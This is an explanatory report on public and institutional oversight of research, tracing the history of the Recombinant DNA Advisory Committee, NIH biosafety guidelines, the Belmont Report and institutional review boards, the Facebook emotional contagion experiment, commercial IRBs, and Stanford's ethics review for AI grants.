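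But these were a few well-informed people. Kaebnick notes that US commissions do little to engage the wider public, and that a lay member who learns the jargon may soon become part of the elite. He also recalls John Arras, a member of Obama's commission, warning that such bodies easily slip into "paint-by-numbers ethics". General principles are often the only ones that all the members can accept.

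Gutmann and Wagner therefore explain well how a commission can reach better advice, but they have a weaker answer to the charge that it narrows what the public discusses. The Nuffield Council's summit of 110 people went further than most American commissions. But the organisers of such an event still choose the question and the experts, and those choices can make the debate thin before any member of the public has spoken.

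## What did public review of genetic engineering achieve?

Public review of genetic engineering got scientists to take strict precautions before anyone knew whether their work was dangerous, and then to relax them as evidence accumulated. The main reviewer was the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bioethics commissions can usually only persuade, but NIH could withdraw grants from scientists who ignored its rules. It had no such power over private companies. In its early years, the RAC also considered only whether the work was safe, not what it should be used for.

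Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They can put the result into a living cell, such as a bacterium, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides.

### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

By 1974 scientists had put toad and fruit fly DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could spread among people, or what effects it would have if it spread.

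That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven scientists asked their colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

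Several of the eleven were delaying their own research. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, which probably helped.

NIH set up the RAC in October 1974. The following February, 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They included 16 members of the press and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). The participants agreed that most of the research could resume if scientists matched safety measures to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* called for higher safety standards at first, which scientists would adjust as they learned more. It also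 asked them to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The organisers limited the meeting to accidents. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, although much of the public cared about genetic alteration. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates, finds that people often saw recombinant DNA as the start of human enhancement, even though the researchers had quite different aims.

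The choice of delegates was also narrow. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1974 group, seems to have picked most of them, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. One notable absentee was Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned successfully against the US biological weapons programme.

There were practical reasons to keep the agenda short. The participants had four days, and they could agree on technical precautions such as air filters far more easily than on the future of the human species. But no later meeting of similar standing took up the questions they left out.

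### How NIH classified an experiment

NIH turned the Asilomar principles into its Guidelines, issued in June 1976. The Guidelines combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used organisms unlikely to survive if they escaped. The levels below come from *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977).

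| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep air from flowing out |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | A common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K12, which does not normally settle in the human gut |
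| EK2 | A weakened version, with laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

A scientist looking for a particular chicken gene might cut up all of a chicken's DNA and put the fragments into *E. coli*, which was called a "shotgun" experiment. Some fragments could contain a hidden virus or a harmful gene, so the Guidelines required P3 and EK2 containment.

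If she first purified the desired fragment to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes, she could lower the containment by one step, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated and thoroughly studied bacteria containing only that gene, P2 with EK1 was enough. If she had used monkey DNA, the original experiment would have needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. In practice, she would have had to find one of the few P4 laboratories, because nobody had yet produced an EK3 system.

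These distinctions were less exact than they look. Singer, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, called estimates of the hazards "conjectural and speculative". But the system rewarded caution, since a scientist who purified her DNA or used a weaker bacterium could work in a cheaper laboratory. It also banned some experiments, including the transfer of genes for very powerful toxins and the release of altered organisms into the environment.

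The scientist estimated the risk herself when she applied for a grant. A committee at her university certified the laboratory, and NIH's grant reviewers checked her estimate. If they could not agree with her, the case could go to the RAC.

The RAC was not very independent of the people it regulated. Of its 14 members in July 1976, only Emmette Redford, a professor of government, came from outside science and medicine. Another member, David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter and was putting fruit fly DNA into bacteria. NIH did consult a second committee, with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, before it issued the Guidelines. But NIH published its draft study of their environmental impact only after they had taken effect. It said that delaying the Guidelines would have made the escape of modified organisms more likely.

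### Why the Guidelines did not bind companies

The Guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) expected others to adopt them. Several federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied them to their own grantees. NIH later required any institution that took its money for recombinant DNA research to follow the Guidelines in all such research, including experiments someone else paid for.

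Companies without federal money did not have to follow the Guidelines. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, helped found Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the technique. The Guidelines applied to his university laboratory but not to Genentech.

In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to close the gap. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with authority over both public and private laboratories. Scientific societies lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and new evidence was making the research look safer. None of the bills passed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), a critical history of the period, Susan Wright calls this result a "non-decision".

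In 1980 NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. A company could register its own safety committee and send its plans to NIH, which promised to protect trade secrets. Companies had reason to take part, since an accident at a firm that had refused would probably have revived the bills in Congress. But NIH could not punish a company that stayed out or ignored its advice. The RAC also discussed some industrial projects in closed sessions to keep them confidential, so this part of the review was not really public.

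### Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes its own law

Cambridge did regulate companies. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings and asked whether such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the council treated recombinant DNA as a public health matter, over which American cities have broad legal powers.

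In January 1977, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some additions, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council made these rules law and banned P4 research. The biologist David Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed.

When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, its investors worried about these rules. But its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and neighbouring towns were unpredictable because they had not settled the question. Biogen's inquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, so the company worked with the city on a new one. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual permit review, because it could lose the permit after spending millions of dollars on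 the site. The council replaced the review with an annual inspection.

The experience of another new company, the Genetics Institute, shows why Biogen was willing to accept this. The Genetics Institute chose neighboring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the laboratory, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge.

Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry by making investment safer. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed them. But in California, Genentech and its rival Cetus looked for towns that were unlikely to regulate them. When Cetus's chosen town passed rules anyway, the company stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. A city could impose terms on Biogen because the company badly wanted to be there, but NIH had nothing that a privately funded company needed as much.

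The city's interests also changed. Vellucci had voted against the 1981 ordinance, but by 1982 Cambridge needed jobs and tax revenue. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci telling him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you," and adding that he wanted the company in Cambridge. The company's permit may have been safe to grant, but the hearing looked tougher to residents than it was.

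### New members and looser rules

On 29 December 1978 the government added 14 members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). This brought the committee to 25. People with no professional stake in the research could now question the scientists from inside the committee, though they were still a minority.

The larger committee soon relaxed the rules. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease had met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that inserting DNA into the K12 strain would not make it cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

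In January 1980 NIH moved most experiments with K12 to the lowest levels of containment. Under the new rules, the chicken experiment would no longer have needed a P3 laboratory. Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the Guidelines voluntary. In 1982 the RAC decided to keep them compulsory for NIH's grantees, but with looser requirements. NIH also replaced the bans with case-by-case review.

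Wright doubts that the evidence justified relaxing the rules so quickly. The experts at Falmouth agreed that K12 was unlikely to become an epidemic strain, but were less sure about other hazards, such as K12 passing its new DNA to bacteria that thrive in the gut. She argues that scientists publicised the reassuring conclusion and said much less about the doubts. Her criticism of how they presented the evidence is persuasive, but the decision has held up well. Laboratories have used altered K12 for half a century without any known outbreak of disease.

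### Martin Cline and the review of gene therapy

In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with a severe inherited anaemia by putting recombinant DNA into their bone marrow cells. He treated one in Israel and the other in Italy, without approval from his university's review board for human research. NIH found that he had broken its rules on recombinant DNA and human subjects, and took away some of his funding. He also had to resign as head of his division.

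NIH used its main sanction against a prominent scientist, whereas IPSO has never used its power to fine a newspaper. The condition on the scientist's grants also applied to his work abroad, where American regulators could not easily have stopped him.

The RAC then began reviewing proposals for gene therapy, which treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. Researchers at institutions bound by the Guidelines had to answer a published list of questions, and the RAC discussed their answers in open meetings. An appendix to NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) sets out these requirements. The questions covered the choice of patients and the wording of consent forms as well as laboratory safety. The RAC refused to consider proposals to alter eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that descendants would inherit. In September 1990, a four-year-old girl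 with an immune deficiency became the first patient to receive a gene therapy that had passed this review.

The same trials also needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Its authority comes from statute, so it could stop a private company's trial, but it kept applications confidential. Researchers complained that two federal reviews caused delay, and in 1995 the agencies worked on combining them. NIH (1995) reported that the FDA would require researchers to answer the RAC's questions too.

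In July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. After public objections, he suggested a compromise in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The RAC would shrink from 25 members to 15 and would discuss new kinds of gene therapy in public, but it would no longer approve individual experiments. NIH adopted the change in 1997.

### What Jesse Gelsinger's death revealed

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers put a corrective gene into an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, and infused the virus into an artery leading to his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

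The FDA found that the team had enrolled him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. The trial's leader had also founded a company that stood to profit from the research.

NIH then asked other researchers for their records. They reported 691 serious adverse events in trials that used adenoviruses. The Guidelines required researchers to report such events when they happened, but they had done so for only 39 of them. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatment did not necessarily cause these events. But without the reports, the RAC could not look for patterns.

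The RAC discussed and approved this trial in 1995, when it still had the power to refuse, so its later loss of that power is not enough to explain the death. Some members had worried about infusing the virus directly into the liver, and the researchers had agreed to use a vein elsewhere. The FDA later had them return to the liver infusion, and nobody told the RAC, which was then being reorganised. Prior review can improve a plan, but it cannot protect patients if researchers depart from the plan or conceal bad results. Reviewers also need continuing access to the trial and a way to check that its reports are complete.

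In 2000 NIH required researchers to finish the RAC's public review before they enrolled any patients. The committee still could not veto a trial.

By 2013 gene therapy was less novel, and the FDA and local committees had much more experience with it. That December the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional trials that other bodies could not assess adequately. NIH adopted this approach in 2016. Two years later, NIH (2018) proposed removing the RAC from the Guidelines, calling the package of changes "a rational next step".

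In 2019, NIH replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which was to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general and did not review individual trials. Ending a duplicate review was reasonable, since most applicants gained little from it. But patients and journalists lost the chance to hear independent experts question researchers about a trial before it began.

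### New federal rules since 2025

The Guidelines outlasted the RAC. NIH (2025) began reforming its biosafety rules in September 2025, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the draft would cover all biohazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". It would also give local safety committees a stronger role. NIH planned to publish the final policy in fall 2026. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH funding, so they would have the same gap as the old ones.

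The White House dealt separately with the most dangerous research. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review work that might give microbes dangerous new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. A policy released in July 2026 bars federal funding for seven kinds of such research. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling the policy the first explicit federal prohibition of dangerous "gain-of-function" research. The 1976 Guidelines had already barred some experiments that would now be called gain-of-function research, including those likely to make plant diseases more virulent.

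An independent board will now assess risky proposals, which the funding agencies used to review themselves. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

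Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Although the 1976 Guidelines had many faults, scientists could look up their experiments in them and see what was required.

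The administration also wants to control privately funded research. As in 1977, that would take an act of Congress.

### Adaptable precaution, or scientists keeping control?

Admirers of this history see it as a model for handling an uncertain technology. Scientists voluntarily paused some experiments, accepted strict rules and loosened them when the evidence supported doing so. Research continued, no known epidemic followed, and patients eventually received insulin and other drugs made by altered bacteria.

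The good safety record does not prove that the precautions were necessary. If K12 was never dangerous, the strict rules mainly delayed research. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the delay was modest because NIH planned from the start to revise the rules regularly. A law with fixed containment levels would have been much harder to relax.

Critics reply that scientists kept control by treating genetic engineering as purely a matter of laboratory safety. If the only question is whether a bacterium can escape, biologists are the natural people to answer it. Wright makes this case in detail. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, made a similar argument for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. In her view, the meeting reinforced the idea that only people with scientific expertise should guide such rules and that "physical risks should be the primary concern" (the Ford School's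 *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*). She thinks this left scientists unprepared for later controversies, especially in poorer countries.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) adds that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. His argument fits the politics of the 2026 policy, whose supporters accuse NIH of funding dangerous work without proper oversight. But much of their anger comes from the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, and it might have been just as strong if Asilomar had included more lawyers and philosophers.

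In 2025 more than 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, and their backgrounds were more varied than those of the participants in 1975. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who helped to organise the meeting, acknowledged that some people regard the 1975 conference as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

The critics are right about the agenda, but they may overestimate how differently the public would have decided on safety. Cambridge's review board, which had no stake in the research, reached conclusions close to NIH's. It also declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it thought were outside its task, so having lay members was not enough by itself to broaden the debate.

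The RAC broadened its work once it had public members and specific proposals for treating patients. It asked whether volunteers understood the risks, and it set a rule against genetic changes that future generations would inherit.

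## How did the Belmont Report's principles become routine review?

Martin Cline lost federal funding partly because he had treated patients without approval from his university's institutional review board (IRB), the American term for a committee that reviews research on humans. Since 1981, IRBs have applied criteria based on the ethical principles in the Belmont Report of 1979. The principles became routine because officials turned them into questions that a committee could answer about one study at a time, and because a university that ignored the answers could lose its grants. How well the boards protect people is much less certain.

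### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to track the course of syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors let the men believe they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin had become the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the Service, took the story to the Associated Press.

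Three years earlier, in 1969, the Centers for Disease Control had asked a panel of experts whether to treat the men in the study. Nobody asked the men, and all but one of the panel's members favoured continuing as before.

Review boards were also fairly common by then. NIH required committee review of some studies at its own hospital from 1953, and in 1966 the Public Health Service told universities to review the human research it funded. The first independent board, with no ties to any research institution, opened in 1968, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). But the boards had no agreed statement of what they should protect, and researchers on a committee could easily share the assumptions of the colleague they were reviewing.

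Congress responded to the scandal with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required any institution seeking a federal health grant for research on people to have a review board. It also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. No more than five of the commission's eleven members could have done such research. The health department had to publish the commission's recommendations and either accept them or explain why it refused.

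The commission named the Belmont Report after the conference centre in Maryland where it had started drafting the principles. Federal health officials rewrote the rules for review boards in 1981 to reflect those principles. In 1991, 15 other departments and agencies adopted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) basic policy, which became known as the Common Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

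### Three principles become a list of criteria

The Belmont Report names three principles and pairs each with a practical procedure. The regulations then turn these procedures into criteria for approving a study (45 CFR 46.111).

| Principle | What it asks | Procedure | Main approval criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to | Informed consent | The researcher will seek each subject's consent and document it, unless the board waives this |
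| Beneficence | Avoid harm, increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms | Weighing risks and benefits | Risks are as low as sound research allows, and reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge expected |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects | The choice of subjects is equitable |

Other criteria cover privacy, safety monitoring and extra safeguards for people vulnerable to pressure. A board may approve a study only if it meets all the criteria that apply.

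Turning the principles into review criteria left out part of what the commission meant by justice. The commission thought that treatments developed with public money should not go only to people who can afford them. Review boards don't control drug prices, so their criterion for justice covers only who takes part in the research.

The regulations also tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy. This limit is sensible, because without it a board could block a study whose likely conclusions it disliked. But it also means that boards don't have to consider harm to people who never took part. John Evans's complaint about "thin" ethics applies well here, since members may ask whether a study treats its subjects properly but not whether society should want the knowledge.

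### One study before a review board

Suppose a university psychologist has a federal grant to study how a night without sleep affects memory. She plans to keep 60 adults awake for 30 hours, take small blood samples and pay each person $400. She wants to recruit at a homeless shelter near campus, because people there can start at short notice.

Under the regulations, the researcher needs approval because she will collect information by interacting with living people, a federal agency is funding the study, and the study does not fit an exempt category such as anonymous surveys.

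They do not fully settle what kind of review she needs. A study carries "minimal risk" if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. New parents often go without sleep, but few people stay awake for 30 hours while having blood taken, so someone has to judge whether the study qualifies. If the risk is minimal and the procedures are on a published list, one experienced board member can review the study alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), that member can approve the study, but only the full board can reject it.

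Suppose the study goes to the full board. A board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including one with no other link to the university. A majority must attend, with at least one non-scientist, and nobody may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The members then apply the criteria:

- **Risk.** The psychologist must reduce the risks. Members decide whether that means excluding people with epilepsy, having a nurse present or paying for taxis home.
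- **Benefit.** The volunteers gain nothing medically, so members must decide whether the knowledge justifies a very unpleasant night. No formula exists for this. If one member fears that warehouses will use the results to justify longer shifts, the regulations tell her to set that concern aside.
- **Selection.** The regulations name economically disadvantaged people as a group that needs particular care, but do not forbid recruiting them. Members would probably object here, since the psychologist chose the shelter for her own convenience.
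- **Consent.** The form must explain the purpose, procedures and risks, and it may not ask volunteers to give up legal rights. The regulations set no maximum payment, so members decide whether $400 would pressure someone with no money into ignoring the risks. They could ask her to pay by the hour, so that a person who leaves early still receives something.

The review board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. University officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected. Meta's Oversight Board has no comparable power over a new Meta policy.

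Once the study starts, the psychologist must get approval for changes and report unexpected problems. Boards depend heavily on researchers to do this, as they depended on the researchers in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. Only six of the eleven boards that GAO examined routinely visited research sites or had their institutions do so.

### Research that needs no approval

HHS and 19 other federal departments and agencies apply some version of the Common Rule to research they conduct or support. The FDA has similar regulations for trials of the drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates, whoever pays for them. A private drug company therefore cannot avoid review by refusing federal grants, whereas Genentech could avoid NIH's genetic engineering rules that way.

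Research that falls outside both sets of regulations needs no federal approval. For example, a private organisation could pay for a study of a new surgical technique without satisfying either set. Many universities review all their human research anyway, but they can relax the standard when no federal agency is involved. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* (2026) allows its board to adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk research of this kind.

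The Common Rule also excludes research on stored data if the researcher cannot readily identify the people in it. A scientist with a federal grant could train an AI model on thousands of medical records without asking a board, as long as someone had removed the names and other identifiers. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making it easier to work out whose records they are. It suggests policymakers consider whether the rule gives people enough protection when researchers use their identifiable data to develop AI.

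### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 people

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether emotions spread online. Its software showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. It hid posts at random from two control groups. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

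People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences were tiny, about one emotional word in every thousand.

Facebook did not tell users about the experiment or let them opt out. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to the company's data policy when they joined. That would not satisfy the Common Rule, which requires researchers to tell people what a particular study involves. Forbes reported that Facebook added "research" to the policy's list of uses for data four months after the experiment.

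Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose review board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results, not data about individual users. The journal's editors later published a statement of concern about consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

A board might well have approved the experiment. Boards can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that the experiment could meet these conditions, since Facebook constantly altered people's feeds and a warning would have affected how they wrote. Even so, a board could have required Facebook to exclude teenagers, consider users with depression and tell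 everyone afterwards, which would have taken little effort.

Facebook attracted criticism because it published the study. If it had run the same test to increase advertising revenue and kept the results private, hardly anyone would have known. It announced a stricter review process in October 2014, but the reviewers were its own staff.

### Forty-three studies and no measure of protection

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American institutional review boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011). The studies described who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and how much decisions varied. None tested whether the boards protected research participants.

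Review boards can treat the same study very differently. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for a low-risk observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and reported the results in 2006. They had designed the study to qualify for the quicker form of review. Ten sites gave it that review, 31 required a full one, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

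The sociologist Laura Stark observed the meetings of three boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that members decided whether to trust a researcher partly by how carefully she had prepared her documents. They also relied on "local precedents", meaning their own board's earlier decisions about similar studies, so each board could be fairly consistent over time while disagreeing with boards at other universities. Courts develop precedents too, but they publish their decisions and higher courts can correct them, whereas review boards usually meet in private and have no common court of appeal.

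Review boards can reasonably disagree about how to weigh a risk, but disagreement over whether a study is exempt is harder to defend. Since 2020, most HHS-supported studies that span several American institutions have had to use a single board. This avoids much duplicated work, but it also lets one careless board put patients at every site at risk.

Boards sometimes fail badly. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of symptoms that included fever and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure the researchers told participants about them.

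Defenders of the system argue that its main benefit is changing what researchers submit. A researcher who knows that a board would refuse to let her deceive sick patients does not submit the plan, so there is no rejection to record. She may also improve a weak consent form before anyone reads it. This would explain how a board that rejects very few studies could still be useful. A university board today would almost certainly reject a plan to withhold penicillin from men with syphilis without telling them.

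But someone could use the same argument to excuse a board that did nothing. Public attitudes, lawsuits and journals' requirements have also changed since 1972, and any of these might deter the researcher. GAO also found it hard to separate a board's contribution from those of sponsors, universities and researchers.

### A fake device and three commercial boards

Independent boards review studies for a fee, and many of them are businesses. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) reported to Congress on an undercover test of three such boards by the GAO. Investigators made up a device to help women heal after surgery and a company to make it. They forged a medical licence for the researcher and sent the study plan to the boards, which they had chosen partly because they required little paperwork.

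One board approved the plan unanimously after asking for minor changes, including a consent form in simpler language. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The other two boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the plan "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Coast IRB of Colorado Springs approved the fake protocol, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast's Daniel Dueber told BioWorld that boards did not have to check applicants' credentials. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence, which supports his point, but the other two saw the danger without detecting the forgery. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned. Coast had also accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which it could have checked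 in an online database. Coast closed soon afterwards.

One failure among three boards chosen in this way does not show how often boards fail. The other half of the test may be more worrying. The investigators set up a fake review board with only a mailbox for an address and advertised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired, and a sixth, which wanted to extend a trial involving invasive surgery to another clinic, sent the trial's documents. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have let it go ahead without registering with any federal agency.

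Commercial review has grown since then. Independent boards made up 2% of American boards in 2021, but their share of drug research under FDA rules rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO. The pandemic may have inflated the 48% figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. WCG and Advarra, two companies owned by private equity firms, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share.

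Speed is one reason for the growth. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards reported taking about three weeks to reach a final decision, while two boards at research institutions reported taking about 18 weeks. Independent boards often meet several times a week and can pay their members. University boards rely mostly on volunteers who have other jobs, and they may spend time improving a study's design as well as checking its ethics.

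The danger is that a company can take its next study elsewhere if a board is too strict, much as a newspaper can leave a press council. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed could weaken protection. Some boards try to prevent this by forbidding members to own shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings.

The evidence that commercial boards do worse is weak. From 2010 to 2021, FDA inspectors found the most serious class of violation in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. But the most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which may be poor measures of how well a board protected people. University boards also have conflicts of interest, because the university wants the grant. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions,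 a quarter of those with a conflict of interest said they had voted on the study concerned.

### Fewer people to check the boards

Even before the recent cuts, the Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, had only about 21 staff. It averaged seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

HHS ended the office's outside advisory committee in March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. It was one of 77 advisory boards HHS disbanded that year, by Scientific American's count in *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says the office shrank to about 10 people, when full staffing would be about 40. The office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. She had just arranged for a new staff member to study parts of the Common Rule she wanted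 to fix, according to Defino (2025), *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*.

In 2023 GAO recommended that the agencies assess whether they inspected enough boards and look for ways to measure how well boards protect people. By December 2025, HHS had reported that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections. The FDA made more progress. It found that independent boards handled about half the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect, and it now plans to visit each of them at least every five years. GAO marked the measurement recommendation as implemented because the agencies had consulted experts, although HHS had not adopted any new measure.

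HHS may also change the rules. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* proposes to exempt more low-risk research from the Common Rule and make it easier to make small changes to approved studies. This could be an improvement, and the veterans' clinics would probably agree, because review board members would spend less time reviewing harmless surveys and have more time for dangerous trials.

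A more sensitive change may follow. In September 2026 Allison Gill, a commentator and critic of the administration, reported that a forthcoming rule, announced in an official notice, would redefine "undue influence" on vulnerable people (Gill (2026), *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*). A narrower definition could make it easier for the psychologist in the sleep study to recruit at the shelter.

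### Stanford makes AI grants depend on a wider review

Much AI research never reaches a review board because it has no human subjects in the legal sense. A team that builds software to predict crime from public records may harm thousands of people without experimenting on any of them. Even if the team needed approval, the board could not consider the long-range effects of using the software.

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, starting with a grant programme at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It made funding depend on review, which had been the most effective part of the older system. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, who designed and evaluated the review, describe it in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021).

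Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal that describes the risks their project could pose to society or to particular groups, and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a conversation. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the process.

For the crime software, a panel might ask whether past arrests depend more on where police patrolled than on where people committed crimes. In response, the researchers could test the software for this error, involve residents of heavily policed areas, or limit who may use it. Unlike an IRB, the panel has no federal criteria to apply, so its decisions depend almost entirely on its members' judgement.

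The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse of the research, and unrepresentative data. It asked some teams for more work but eventually supported every project.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to use it again. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers also had a reason to speak well of the review, because it controlled their funding. Still, changing more than half of the designs would be a substantial effect for such a short review, especially if researchers made the changes before they had done much work.

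The evaluation did not test whether the finished projects did less harm. It also cannot show how the panel would handle a profitable or prestigious project it thought should not go ahead, because the panel had not turned one down. Stanford controls only the grants it attaches to the review, and a company that pays for the same research itself does not have to submit a statement to anyone.

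## How can an oversight body's independence and influence be measured?

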